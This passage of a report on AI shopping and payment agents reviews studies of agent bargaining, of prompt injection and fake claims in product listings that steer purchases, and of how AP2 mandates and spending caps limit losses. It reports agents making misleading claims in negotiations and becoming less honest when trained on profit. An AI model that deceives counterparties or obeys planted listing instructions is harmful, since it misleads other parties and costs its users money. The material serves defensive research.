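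Dishonesty is another possible dividing line. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with each other, lists two strategies under deceptive bargaining. In the first, an agent misrepresents its position, for example by claiming to have finished a job that it hasn't. In the second, policy exploitation, an agent finds a flaw in its counterpart and builds a strategy around it. "Deceptive" fits this strategy less well, because it need not involve a lie. For example, a buyer who discovers that a selling agent always gives in after the fourth request can repeat the request until it does.

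Misleading statements are too common among current agents for each one to count as an attack, though. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over groceries. In some games, one side knew both price limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it withheld information without lying and 1 meant that it made misleading but technically true claims. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some older, smaller models even invented rival offers.

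The misleading claims in the grocery games weren't profitable. When Opus 4.7 sold with full information to a buyer without it, the seller kept only 28% of the surplus. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents on their profits, the agents got better deals and became less honest. A shop that trains its sales agent purely on revenue could therefore end up with one that deceives customers, even if nobody at the shop planned it. Wang and colleagues used the same training signal for their attacker.

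A better line separates false claims about the bargainer's own wishes from false claims about things both sides have to rely on, such as the goods, the rules and the speaker's identity. Most people who haggle expect the other side to exaggerate its reluctance, but not to impersonate the marketplace. The table applies this distinction to tactics from the experiments and the laptop example.

| What the counterparty does | Bargaining or attack? | What might protect the agent |
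|---|---|---|
| Opens with an extreme offer | Bargaining | A market price to compare it with |
| Keeps asking for the lowest acceptable price | Bargaining | Keeping the limit out of the agent's messages |
| Invents a rival offer or a deadline | Disputed | Giving no weight to claims the agent can't check |
| Lies about the condition of the goods | Attack | Inspection and a right to return them |
| Sends a fake notice from the marketplace | Attack | Labels that show who sent each message |
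| Misstates how the payoff works | Attack | Code that calculates the payoff separately |

None of these studies tested the suggested protections in a real market. A platform can ban sellers who send fake notices, but it can hardly ban low offers, so an agent has to withstand low offers by itself.

An agent's weakness can cause harm even when the tactic that exploits it is legitimate. A seller who asks for an agent's budget isn't attacking it, but if the agent reveals the budget, its developer has a security problem, because the seller can cause the failure and profit from it.

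Researchers could measure the two parts separately by repeating the profit search under increasingly strict rules. The first search would allow any message, the second would bar the attacker from impersonating anyone, and the third would allow only numbers. The differences in profit would show how much a platform could save by policing messages. Some of the loss would probably remain even with numbers alone, because when Liang and Xu removed all conversation from their negotiations, each company's models still divided the surplus much as before.

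## How can listings, reviews and messages steer what an agent buys?

An agent has to choose a product and a seller before it can bargain over a price. Sellers try to influence that choice, often legally, as they do with human shoppers. A shop pays for a better place on the page, a plumber answers enquiries quickly, and a manufacturer describes its kettle in flattering terms. Less honest sellers invent awards or reviews, or hide instructions for the agent in their listings. The table lists tactics from the most legitimate to the most hostile.

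| Influence | Where it acts on the agent's choice | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the page | Which listings the agent opens, and which it favours among those it has read | Yes |
| Speed of reply | When the agent stops comparing offers | Yes |
| Persuasive wording | How much weight the agent gives each product's merits | Yes, if true |
| False credentials, sales figures or reviews | The facts the agent compares | No |
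| False information on other websites | What the agent finds when it looks something up | No |
| Hidden instructions | Whether the agent makes a real comparison at all | No |

### Position, price and labels

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure how much each part of a page affects an agent's choice. The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, using Amazon listings from eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. The agent looked at the page and picked one product for a typical person.

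For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because each product's position and labels were random, product quality could not explain why an agent consistently favored a particular position or label.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured products in the top row, but in different columns. If Claude picks a product 4.5% of the time at the bottom right, the researchers estimate that it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

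They fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product gets a score and a higher score makes a sale more likely. The score falls by *d* × ln(price). An advantage that adds *a* to the score therefore lets the seller multiply its price by

*e*^(*a*/*d*)

without losing sales. For Claude, the top row adds 1.224 and *d* is 1.623, so the seller could charge about 2.13 times as much, an increase of 113%. The table applies the same calculation to the other published estimates.

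| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures are probably extrapolations, since the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market. Even so, an extra tenth of a star seems worth a lot of money, which gives a dishonest seller a good reason to buy fake reviews.

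Some common sales tactics made agents less likely to choose a product. A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. A label saying that only a few were left had no clear effect on two models and made Gemini less likely to choose the product.

Sellers can also gain by rewriting their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the buying agent, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no detectable difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

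A listing's position also affects whether an agent reads it before choosing. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people do and were less affected by rank, but they were still less likely to open lower-ranked listings. They opened listings in the middle of the ranking least often.

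### Magentic Marketplace

Someone hiring a builder has to contact several firms and wait for replies, unlike someone browsing products on an online shop's page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, describes a simulated market of this kind. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. Agents also run the businesses, which are Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other. The larger market in each version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

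Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A customer's gain from a purchase is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value to the customer of getting everything they asked for, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets the whole request and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants enchiladas and outdoor seating, and enchiladas cost $11 on average, so *V* is $22. A $10 plate at a restaurant with outdoor seating gives a gain of $12. The same plate at a restaurant without it gives a loss of $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

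The researchers compared the agents with simple rules that used only some of the information. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than picking a random business that sold the right items or picking the cheapest of those businesses without checking the extras. When the search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare.

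In the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with its usual settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

#### First-proposal bias

Every model strongly favoured the first offer. Depending on the model and market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third rarely. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10 to 30 times advantage for response speed over quality. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most, but with contractors it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5, which is well below the reported range.

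The size of the ratio is uncertain. GPT-4.1's percentages match 9 and 2 purchases out of 15, so the tests may have been small, and a ratio can change greatly when its smaller number is close to zero. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, customers lost nothing by accepting the first offer, and the result shows that agents stop comparing but not that they pass up better offers.

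In a real market, taking the first offer would cost money. Suppose three suitable restaurants offer the same meal for $9, $10 and $11. An agent that compares them pays $9. One that takes the first offer pays $10 on average if the replies arrive in random order, and $11 every time if the most expensive restaurant's software always replies first. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this bias also helps explain the harm from longer search results, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

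An agent's choices are also poor evidence of its preferences if it always takes the first option. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, therefore checks for order effects before it measures what a model prefers.

Search order mattered much less than reply order in Magentic Marketplace. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the search results. But GPT-4.1 had a strong position bias in the mock shop, even when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain list of data. The shop offered eight options instead of three, and the agent couldn't ask the sellers anything, so position bias may depend on how much other information the agent has.

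#### Manipulated descriptions

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. They tested five strategies against an honest control:

- invented awards and certifications
- invented reviews and claims of popularity
- false warnings about competitors, such as contaminated food
- a planted instruction to choose the business
- a stronger injection, with a fake emergency notice saying that competitors had closed or were under investigation

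They scored each strategy by the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that the manipulative business received.

| Model | Results without manipulation | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Better than two of the simple rules | Almost no effect from any strategy |
| GPT-4.1 | Near the optimum with perfect search | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Near the optimum with perfect search | Little effect, except 1.6 payments out of 3 for the stronger injection with restaurants |
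| GPT-4o | Better than two of the simple rules | Injections often captured every payment, and other strategies also worked |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Good with perfect search, much worse with ordinary search | Vulnerable to injections, fake credentials and fake popularity |
| Qwen3-4B | Good with perfect search, much worse with ordinary search | Vulnerable to injections, fake credentials and fake popularity |
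| Qwen3-14B | Often failed to complete a purchase | Too few payments to judge |

Qwen3-14B shows that an agent can look resistant to attacks because it hardly buys anything. Testers therefore need to report successful purchases alongside attack results, as AgentDojo does.

The businesses in this market also never learned from failed attempts, as an adaptive attacker would.

### What is a plain sentence worth?

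The fake credentials in Magentic Marketplace were conspicuous, with capital letters and several awards at once. A subtler claim may work better. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models a choice between two closely matched products, one of which had an added sentence of sales copy. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how much the sentence is worth to the seller.

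| Claim added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Top seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine out of ten buyers keep it | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

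For GPT-4o, the 10,000-customer claim was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. The last claim is especially odd because the competing product's description gave the same fact, that one in ten buyers returned it.

Claude Sonnet did respond to the claims, despite its low figures. At equal prices, it usually preferred the product with the expert recommendation, but it switched as soon as that product cost slightly more, which is still the better behaviour for the buyer.

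Buecheler and colleagues did not treat any of the claims they gave the models as false. If 10,000 people really bought the headphones, that is some evidence of quality, and a buyer might reasonably pay a little extra. If the seller made the number up, the whole $17 is a loss. That loss is close to the $20 gain in the earlier example of a planted listing, and inventing a number costs the seller almost nothing.

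The test is limited because it used mostly old models and only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and the options in each pair differed only in the claim and the price. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, agents had to find particular dishes and extras at the lowest price, so an award was irrelevant to most of what they were checking. Persuasion probably works best when products are hard to tell apart. However, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports large shifts in a more realistic web shop, where researchers varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges.

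Repeating a message may also strengthen its effect. In *AgentLAB* (2026), researchers put persuasive text in both search results and product pages, and agents switched to products that cost two to three times as much. In one example, the cheapest shirt cost $13.71, but the agent bought one for $49.99, although its task had not changed.

An attacker can search for wording that works, as in the bargaining experiments. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on product lists, most with ten items. An automated attacker rewrote the text added to the last product up to five times. That product's chance of ranking in the top three rose from 16.5% to 47.0% with argument-style text and to 66.7% with review-style text.

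Those success rates may overstate how well the rewritten text would work in a real shop. The model was given the target product whatever its new text said, but a real shop's search system would first have to select it from thousands of products. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) points out that several earlier studies also gave the model every candidate at once. Rewriting a product's text could make the search system more or less likely to select it, so a realistic test has to include the search step.

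### Have newer models become harder to steer?

Newer models are much better at resisting hidden instructions. In Magentic Marketplace, these instructions could divert all of a market's purchases when the agents ran on GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The injection tests described earlier show attacks succeeding even less often during 2026. The attacks that still succeed matter for payments. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), hidden instructions in product descriptions could change which product an agent ranked first without invalidating any of the payment system's signatures.

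Models have also become better at simple comparisons. Allouah and colleagues offered models eight products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o missed it 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 still failed about 9% of the time when the price difference was small.

Preferences for certain positions and labels have lasted longer. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues repeated the mock-shop experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview for a later version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. Position still affected what the models bought, in ways that varied by model, and a platform's endorsement still raised sales. An update can also change a bias without removing it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the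 top.

Stronger models can be more vulnerable to one recent attack. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) had agents rank seven listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs or rental homes. One listing truthfully said that it did not involve a certain ingredient or practice, using a term the attacker had invented so that the agent would not know it. A web search then returned false information linking the term to serious harm. To protect its user, the agent marked down the other six listings for not saying they were free of it.

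This made Claude models, including Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro more likely to put the attacker's listing in their top two in most categories. With GPT 5.4 and the Grok models, the listing tended to do no better than before, and sometimes did worse. Davidson and colleagues think this is because developers train models to give search results less authority than the user's own words. Within each company's range, the stronger model was also more likely to look up the unknown term, as a careful shopper normally should, and more reasoning generally made a search more likely.

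The researchers supplied the false search result themselves, so the rankings don't show how often a real search engine would return a planted page. They expect that getting one returned would be easy, because no genuine page would compete for an invented word. The models are also older than the best available in late 2026. Still, more capable agents may not solve the problem by checking more, since what they check may also be false.

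### Filters and independent checks

A prompt injection filter scans for instructions, and a false sales figure contains none. A claim such as "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" can be true in one listing and false in another, so no filter can verify it from the listing alone. Blocking every such claim would also penalise honest sellers.

The invented-ingredient attack gets past filters at every stage. Its listing is true and contains no instruction, the false web page only reports a supposed danger, and the agent's final answer is an ordinary recommendation. *SCI-Defense* proposes checking for the structure of persuasion rather than for instructions. That could catch elaborate arguments and fake reviews, but a short false statement written like a specification has little structure to detect.

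Instructing agents to resist these influences has had limited success. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore a listing's position did not substantially reduce its effect. When they added an instruction to prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick" labels, but some position bias remained.

Changes to the market might help more. The perfect search in Magentic Marketplace brought two models close to the best possible result, although no real search engine knows each customer's needs so exactly. A platform could also hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together, a remedy Bansal and colleagues did not test. This would remove the advantage of replying first, but an agent that simply picks the top offer would still not compare them.

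Catching false claims requires checking them against something the seller doesn't control, and the right check depends on the claim. Buecheler and colleagues stress that the claims they call "plausible" are not verified, and that a deployed system would need checks they do not provide.

| Claim | Possible check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | The platform's sales records | Sales elsewhere, or purchases by the seller's friends |
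| Award or certificate | The issuer's public register | A real certificate for a different product |
| Customer reviews | Proof that the reviewer bought the product | Paid reviewers who did buy it |
| Condition of a used item | Inspection, or payment held until delivery | Faults that appear later |
| Danger in a rival product | A regulator or several unrelated sources | New dangers that nobody has confirmed yet |

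None of the experiments above measured how much money such checks would save. In the two-product test, rejecting a false claim should save close to the claim's full value, or $17 for GPT-4o's headphones, because the products were otherwise identical. Real savings would be smaller if sellers switched to claims that nobody can check.

Davidson and colleagues consider source recognition the only promising direction for defending against their attack, but they expect that checking whether other pages support a source would cost too much at scale. A cheaper precaution could be for the agent to check whether the rival products contain the supposedly dangerous ingredient, because a listing that doesn't mention an ingredient is no evidence that the product contains it.

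The platform also has to separate verified facts from the seller's own text. An "Overall Pick" label was worth between 65% and 138% of the price in the mock shop, so sellers have a strong reason to imitate it. If the agent receives the label in a field that only the platform can fill in, a seller who types the same words into a description shouldn't get the same benefit. The agent would still have to trust the platform, which earns money from the sellers it endorses.

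## Do signed mandates and spending limits prevent these losses?

Signed mandates and spending limits can stop an agent from paying a stranger or going over budget. They do much less to stop it from making a bad choice within those limits.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows both the strengths of signed mandates and the gap they leave. Google created this open standard so that merchants and payment companies could check what an agent's user had authorised. In April, Google announced that it was giving the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, a non-profit industry group (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments working group (Biometric Update, *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*). Adoption was still at an early stage in late July 2026, when Lumar,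 a website-analysis company, knew of pilots but no verified production use by a third party.

### How AP2 authorises a payment

AP2 sets rules for producing and checking digitally signed records. It doesn't choose products or move money. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone alters the record after signing, the check fails.

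An AP2 purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the items and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card or account. It goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which sets out how to use AP2 within a wider shopping standard, says that the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds".

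#### When the user is present

The Agent Payments Protocol's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, has the following steps for a user who approves the final basket.

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the items, price and terms.
2. The agent picks a payment method and drafts both mandates.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the user what the mandates contain.
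4. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each includes a hash of the merchant's record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the basket.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks that the basket is still the same and requests payment.
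7. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this basket. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

Because language models are banned in step 3, a misled agent can propose the wrong basket but can't show the user one basket and get her signature on another.

#### When the user is away

Version 0.2 added purchases without the user present. Google's example is an agent that buys scarce tickets the moment they go on sale. The user first approves "open" mandates, which contain her limits and the agent's public key. Once the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the limits in the open ones.

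The user can limit the merchants, products, quantities, recipients, payment methods, amounts and payment dates. She can allow repeat purchases and set a total budget for them. If a merchant's software doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the limit as violated and can ask the user to approve the purchase herself.

Only the merchant, or a company it hires, has to check the product limits before payment. The credential provider checks the payment limits. A dishonest merchant could therefore ignore the list of permitted products but couldn't charge more than the cap. In a dispute, the signed records would show that the product was wrong.

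#### What each signature proves

| Who signs | What they sign | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The basket | The merchant offered these items at this price and on these terms |
| User, through the trusted surface | Closed mandates | The user approved this basket and this payment |
| User, through the trusted surface | Open mandates | The user approved these limits for this agent |
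| Agent | Closed mandates, when the user is away | This agent chose this basket |
| Merchant and payment processor | Receipts | They accepted or rejected the transaction |

AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign for the user with its own key, after the user consents through the company's trusted surface. In that case, a valid signature proves only that the company vouches for the user's consent.

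None of these signatures proves that the agent chose well. The Agent Payments Protocol's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and requires everyone to treat agents as potential attackers. If an injection leads an agent to pick a bad product, the document promises only that the user's limits will contain the loss. The protocol's FAQ is less careful. It cites signed proof of intent as what prevents an incorrect purchase, but that proof helps only when the purchase differs from what the user signed.

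### How do other payment schemes compare?

Other schemes check different things, and some can work together with AP2, which has sample code for paying through x402.

| Scheme | Main check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user approved the basket, or approved limits that it meets | Whether the basket was a good choice |
| x402 | The payment matches the server's demand | Whether the user wanted the service, and whether it is any good |
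| Machine Payments Protocol | The same as x402, and optionally that the server carries out the exact request the agent paid for | The same as x402 |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent's card token is valid and the payment is within the delegated limits | Whether the purchase was a good choice |

The payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo wrote the Machine Payments Protocol. Mao and colleagues explain that a server using it can tie a payment to a fingerprint of the agent's request, so the server can detect if someone intercepts the payment and attaches it to a different request. The protocol also has a session mode, in which an agent sets money aside once and then signs a small voucher for each use.

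Mastercard's scheme suits ordinary purchases better than streams of tiny ones, because the card network has to authorise each payment separately, according to *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, a survey by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues. They list "misuse under valid authorization" among the main unsolved problems in blockchain payments, and the table suggests that card payments have the same problem.

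Surveys of these standards, which change quickly, are not always reliable. Mao and colleagues say AP2 has an escrow that locks the money until both sides confirm the deal, but AP2's version 0.2 documentation describes no such feature. A company that needs escrow should check the current specification of any scheme before relying on it.

### A bad purchase that passes every check

Suppose a user wants headphones for long flights and will pay up to $200. Her agent finds three pairs at one shop. She is about to board a plane, so she approves an open mandate that lets the agent choose any of the three. The description of the worst pair includes a false claim that audio experts recommend it. The agent relies on this claim and buys that pair for $190.

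| Check | What the user approved | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | This shop | Bought from this shop | Pass |
| Product | Any of three pairs | Bought one of the three | Pass |
| Quantity | One | Bought one | Pass |
| Amount | Up to $200 | Paid $190 | Pass |
| Recipient | This shop | Paid this shop | Pass |
| Time | Within 24 hours | Bought after two hours | Pass |
| Agent | The key in the open mandate | Signed with that key | Pass |

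If she had known the facts, she would have paid at most $120 for this pair, so her surplus was −$70. The best of the three cost $150 and was worth $180 to her, which would have given her a surplus of $30. The false claim cost her $100, even though no signature or limit failed.

Approving the final basket herself might not have helped, because the trusted surface would have shown her the right product and price. To discover the problem, she would have had to research the headphones herself, which she had asked the agent to do.

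A tighter mandate would help in some cases. In the Agent Payments Protocol's sample purchase of $199 trainers with a $200 cap, the mandate permits one product from one merchant and expires after an hour, so the agent can't switch to a different pair. But someone has to choose the trainers before the agent drafts the mandate. If the user chose them, the agent hasn't saved her much work, and if the agent chose them, a false claim could already have misled it.

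The records may also omit the cause of the loss. The basket in AP2's sample includes the product's name, price, delivery terms and 30-day return policy, but not its description. If the headphone shop did the same, the signed record would prove what the user bought but not that the listing mentioned audio experts. Merchants could choose to add a hash of the full listing, which would let the user prove later what her agent had read.

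AP2 also allows developers to create new limits if they define exactly how to test them. A limit such as "no more than 10% above the average price at three named shops" seems feasible and would catch some overcharging. It would not have stopped the headphones purchase if every shop sold them for $190. A limit on quality would need a trustworthy score that the seller couldn't influence, and someone would have to maintain it for every product.

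### Testing AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth*

*Whispers of Wealth* describes two attacks on a working AP2 system. The researchers built the system with Google's agent toolkit and used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents: the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider. In every run, the user asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use.

In the first attack, a merchant hid instructions in a product description to make the shopping agent rank that product first. The agent ranked it first in all ten runs with the instructions and in none of the ten runs without them. In six of the attacked runs, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the effect of the instructions is less clear.

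In the second attack, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data. The system exposed another account's data in two of ten runs, and in three more it partly attempted to get the data.

The cryptography worked as designed in both attacks. The ranking attack took effect before anyone signed anything, so the signatures protected whatever the misled agent proposed.

The success rates are rough because each attack was run only ten times. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 100% for the ranking attack and from 3% to 56% for the data attack. The researchers wrote their attack prompts by hand and tested one shopping request on one model, which newer models have replaced. They measured how the agent ranked the products, not what the user bought. A user who wanted a particular brand might have noticed the wrong one before approving the basket.

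Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most planted instructions in Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market of restaurants and builders, so the 100% success rate probably depends on the attack's wording and the shop's design as well as on the model.

The researchers used an older version of AP2, which had three main types of mandate. Version 0.2 has two, but this change shouldn't affect the ranking attack because neither version controls how an agent compares products.

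Version 0.2 of AP2 might affect the data attack, in which the test system sometimes accepted a user's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's data without checking again. This version makes the credential provider responsible for verifying that an agent may use a payment credential, and it requires ordinary code to do all such checks. A system that follows both rules should refuse these requests, at least for payment details, so the attack is best seen as a warning about how companies implement AP2.

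### Failures that cross layers

Mao and colleagues sort the threats to financial agents into five dimensions and argue that attacks often begin in one part of a system and cause the loss in another. The last column of the table is a judgement about mandates, based on how AP2 works.

| Dimension | Example of a failure | What a mandate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | Planted text or a poisoned memory changes the agent's decision | Limit the loss |
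| Transaction authorisation | The agent pays more than the user allowed | Block the payment |
| Inter-agent trust | A counterparty lies or manipulates a negotiation | Prove who signed, but not whether they were honest |
| Market manipulation | Agents push prices up or down | Very little, since each trade can be within its limits |
| Regulatory compliance | An agent splits payments to avoid money-laundering checks | Provide records for investigators |

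Mao and colleagues listed the main layers of an agent system, such as reasoning, tools, key storage, settlement and identity. For each pair, they asked whether a failure in one layer could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's own defences. They identified 12 such attack paths. Two of them start with a compromised tool, but mandates protect against only one of these two.

Suppose an agent uses a price-comparison tool that an attacker controls. The tool falsely reports that a $190 pair of headphones normally sells for $260, so the agent reasonably concludes that it is a bargain and buys it. The payment layer approves the order because it is valid and both the product and the price are permitted. To catch the error, the agent would have to check the tool's figure against an independent source before buying.

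**Tool to transaction.** This time the agent correctly chooses the $150 pair, but a compromised checkout tool replaces the shop's account with a thief's. If the tool does this after the agent signs, the signature no longer matches and the payment fails. If it does this before the agent signs, the credential provider rejects the payment because the thief isn't on the user's list of permitted recipients. Without such a list, the payment could go through if the thief also supplied a matching basket.

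Mao and colleagues count both paths among the four most immediate risks. The other two are planted text that triggers a payment and malicious code in a component the agent's developer installed.

The evidence for the 12 paths is uneven. Mao and colleagues mark three of them as more speculative because few published works directly support them:

- a gap in regulation that lets criminals launder money through agents
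- a hidden flaw, planted during a model's training, that defeats a spending check
- dishonest evaluators who release money from escrow

The survey later calls only the first two speculative, but by its own count of supporting sources, the label should arguably cover more paths. The escrow path has two directly supporting sources, while three paths without the label have only one each, including an attack that tricks an agent into misusing its wallet keys. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't show how likely each attack is.

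### What do spending controls achieve, and what do they cost?

#### Caps

A cap works even if the agent is completely fooled, because code outside the model enforces it. The most a user can lose on one purchase is

cap − value of the goods to the user

With a $200 cap, she can lose up to $80 on headphones worth $120 to her, or the full $200 if nothing arrives. A $160 cap would have blocked the $190 pair and still allowed the best one. But she would have had to know, before the agent finished comparing, that $160 was enough. If she sets the cap too low, the agent may be unable to buy anything suitable.

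Spending caps work best against thieves who want to take as much as they can, and barely affect a seller who earns a small amount from each misled agent. The attacker in the earlier planted-listing example made $20 a sale, and a $200 cap would not reduce that profit.

Losses can also add up across purchases. AP2 lets one mandate cover repeat payments, so a $200 cap on each of 12 monthly purchases allows $2,400 in total. A $1,000 total budget would more than halve that, but someone would then have to track the agent's total spending.

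An agent with a mandate for a single purchase must not use it for a second basket unless it has received a rejection of the first. AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. If the agent's software failed and nobody else checked, the agent could make two $190 purchases under one $200 mandate.

A spending cap can help a seller who learns it, as the bargaining experiments showed. AP2 puts the cap in the payment mandate, which a merchant doesn't normally receive. A merchant that processes its own payments could see the cap, but only after signing the price, so it would help mainly with the next sale. But AP2 can't stop an agent from telling a seller its cap during a negotiation.

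#### Lists of permitted merchants

A list of permitted recipients is probably the best protection against diverted payments. In the earlier business-trip attack, it would have blocked the payment to the attacker's wallet. But the payment could still have gone through if the misled agent had put the wallet on the list when drafting the mandate and the user had approved the mandate without recognising the name.

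A list of permitted merchants gives less protection on a large marketplace. If the marketplace itself is the merchant, permitting it may also permit thousands of independent sellers, including dishonest ones. Buyers can also pay more, because an agent can't use a cheaper shop that isn't on the list. New shops lose sales as well, and users may permit only the few large retailers they already know.

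#### Confirmations

A confirmation on a trusted surface should catch mistakes that the user can see, such as the wrong size, two laptops instead of one or an unfamiliar recipient. It doesn't catch false claims that the user has no time to verify. The user also confirms after the agent has discarded the alternatives, so she may not learn that a better option cost $40 less. A developer could improve the screen by showing the best rejected option and the main reason for the choice, although a misled agent might give a misleading reason.

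Confirmations take time and require the user to be available, so an agent waiting for approval can miss the scarce tickets in Google's example. People who approve dozens of routine purchases may also stop reading the requests. The record would still show consent, but it would lose most of its value. *Preference Is Not Permission* proposes asking only when there is little evidence that the user wants the purchase, which would reduce both problems.

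Some systems require several agents to approve a large payment. Mao and colleagues warn that this helps only if the agents are independent. Two agents that run on the same model may both accept the same false claim.

#### Escrow

Escrow protects a buyer who receives nothing, or receives something that clearly breaks the agreement. The laptop buyer from the earlier example could have had the battery tested before the seller received the $450, and got his money back if it failed.

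Escrow gives weaker protection against a bad bargain. If the battery had been fine, the escrow would have released the $450 for a laptop that usually sells for $350, because the seller would have delivered what the buyer agreed to buy.

Someone also has to judge the delivery. A courier's record may be enough for a parcel, but when an evaluator is needed, that evaluator may be careless, take a bribe or secretly work for the seller. Mao and colleagues suggest that evaluators should put up a deposit and lose it if they cheat. The deposit makes cheating more expensive, but honest evaluators would presumably charge more to cover the risk of losing it. The seller also has to wait for the money, so escrow makes more sense for a used laptop than for a five-cent data request.

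#### Delayed settlement

A delay gives the user or the bank time to notice a problem while they can still stop the payment. AP2 lets a user set the earliest date on which a payment may happen. If she set it to two days after the order, she could review the purchase when her flight landed. But the date alone doesn't give her a right to cancel. The merchant or the payment company would have to offer one.

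Delays suit purchases that can wait a day or two, but not services that require payment before they respond, as with x402, or markets where prices change by the minute. Merchants may also refuse to reserve or ship goods until they are sure they will be paid. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check. The headphone buyer, for example, would need to learn within two days that the audio experts never existed.

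## What further failures appear when many agents trade with each other?

Some losses arise only when several agents react to one another. A mandate covers one principal's purchase, and most of the tests described so far examine one agent or one pair, so they can miss these losses. For example, buyers as a group can pay far more than they would if sellers competed, even though each agent passes its own test and every payment clears.

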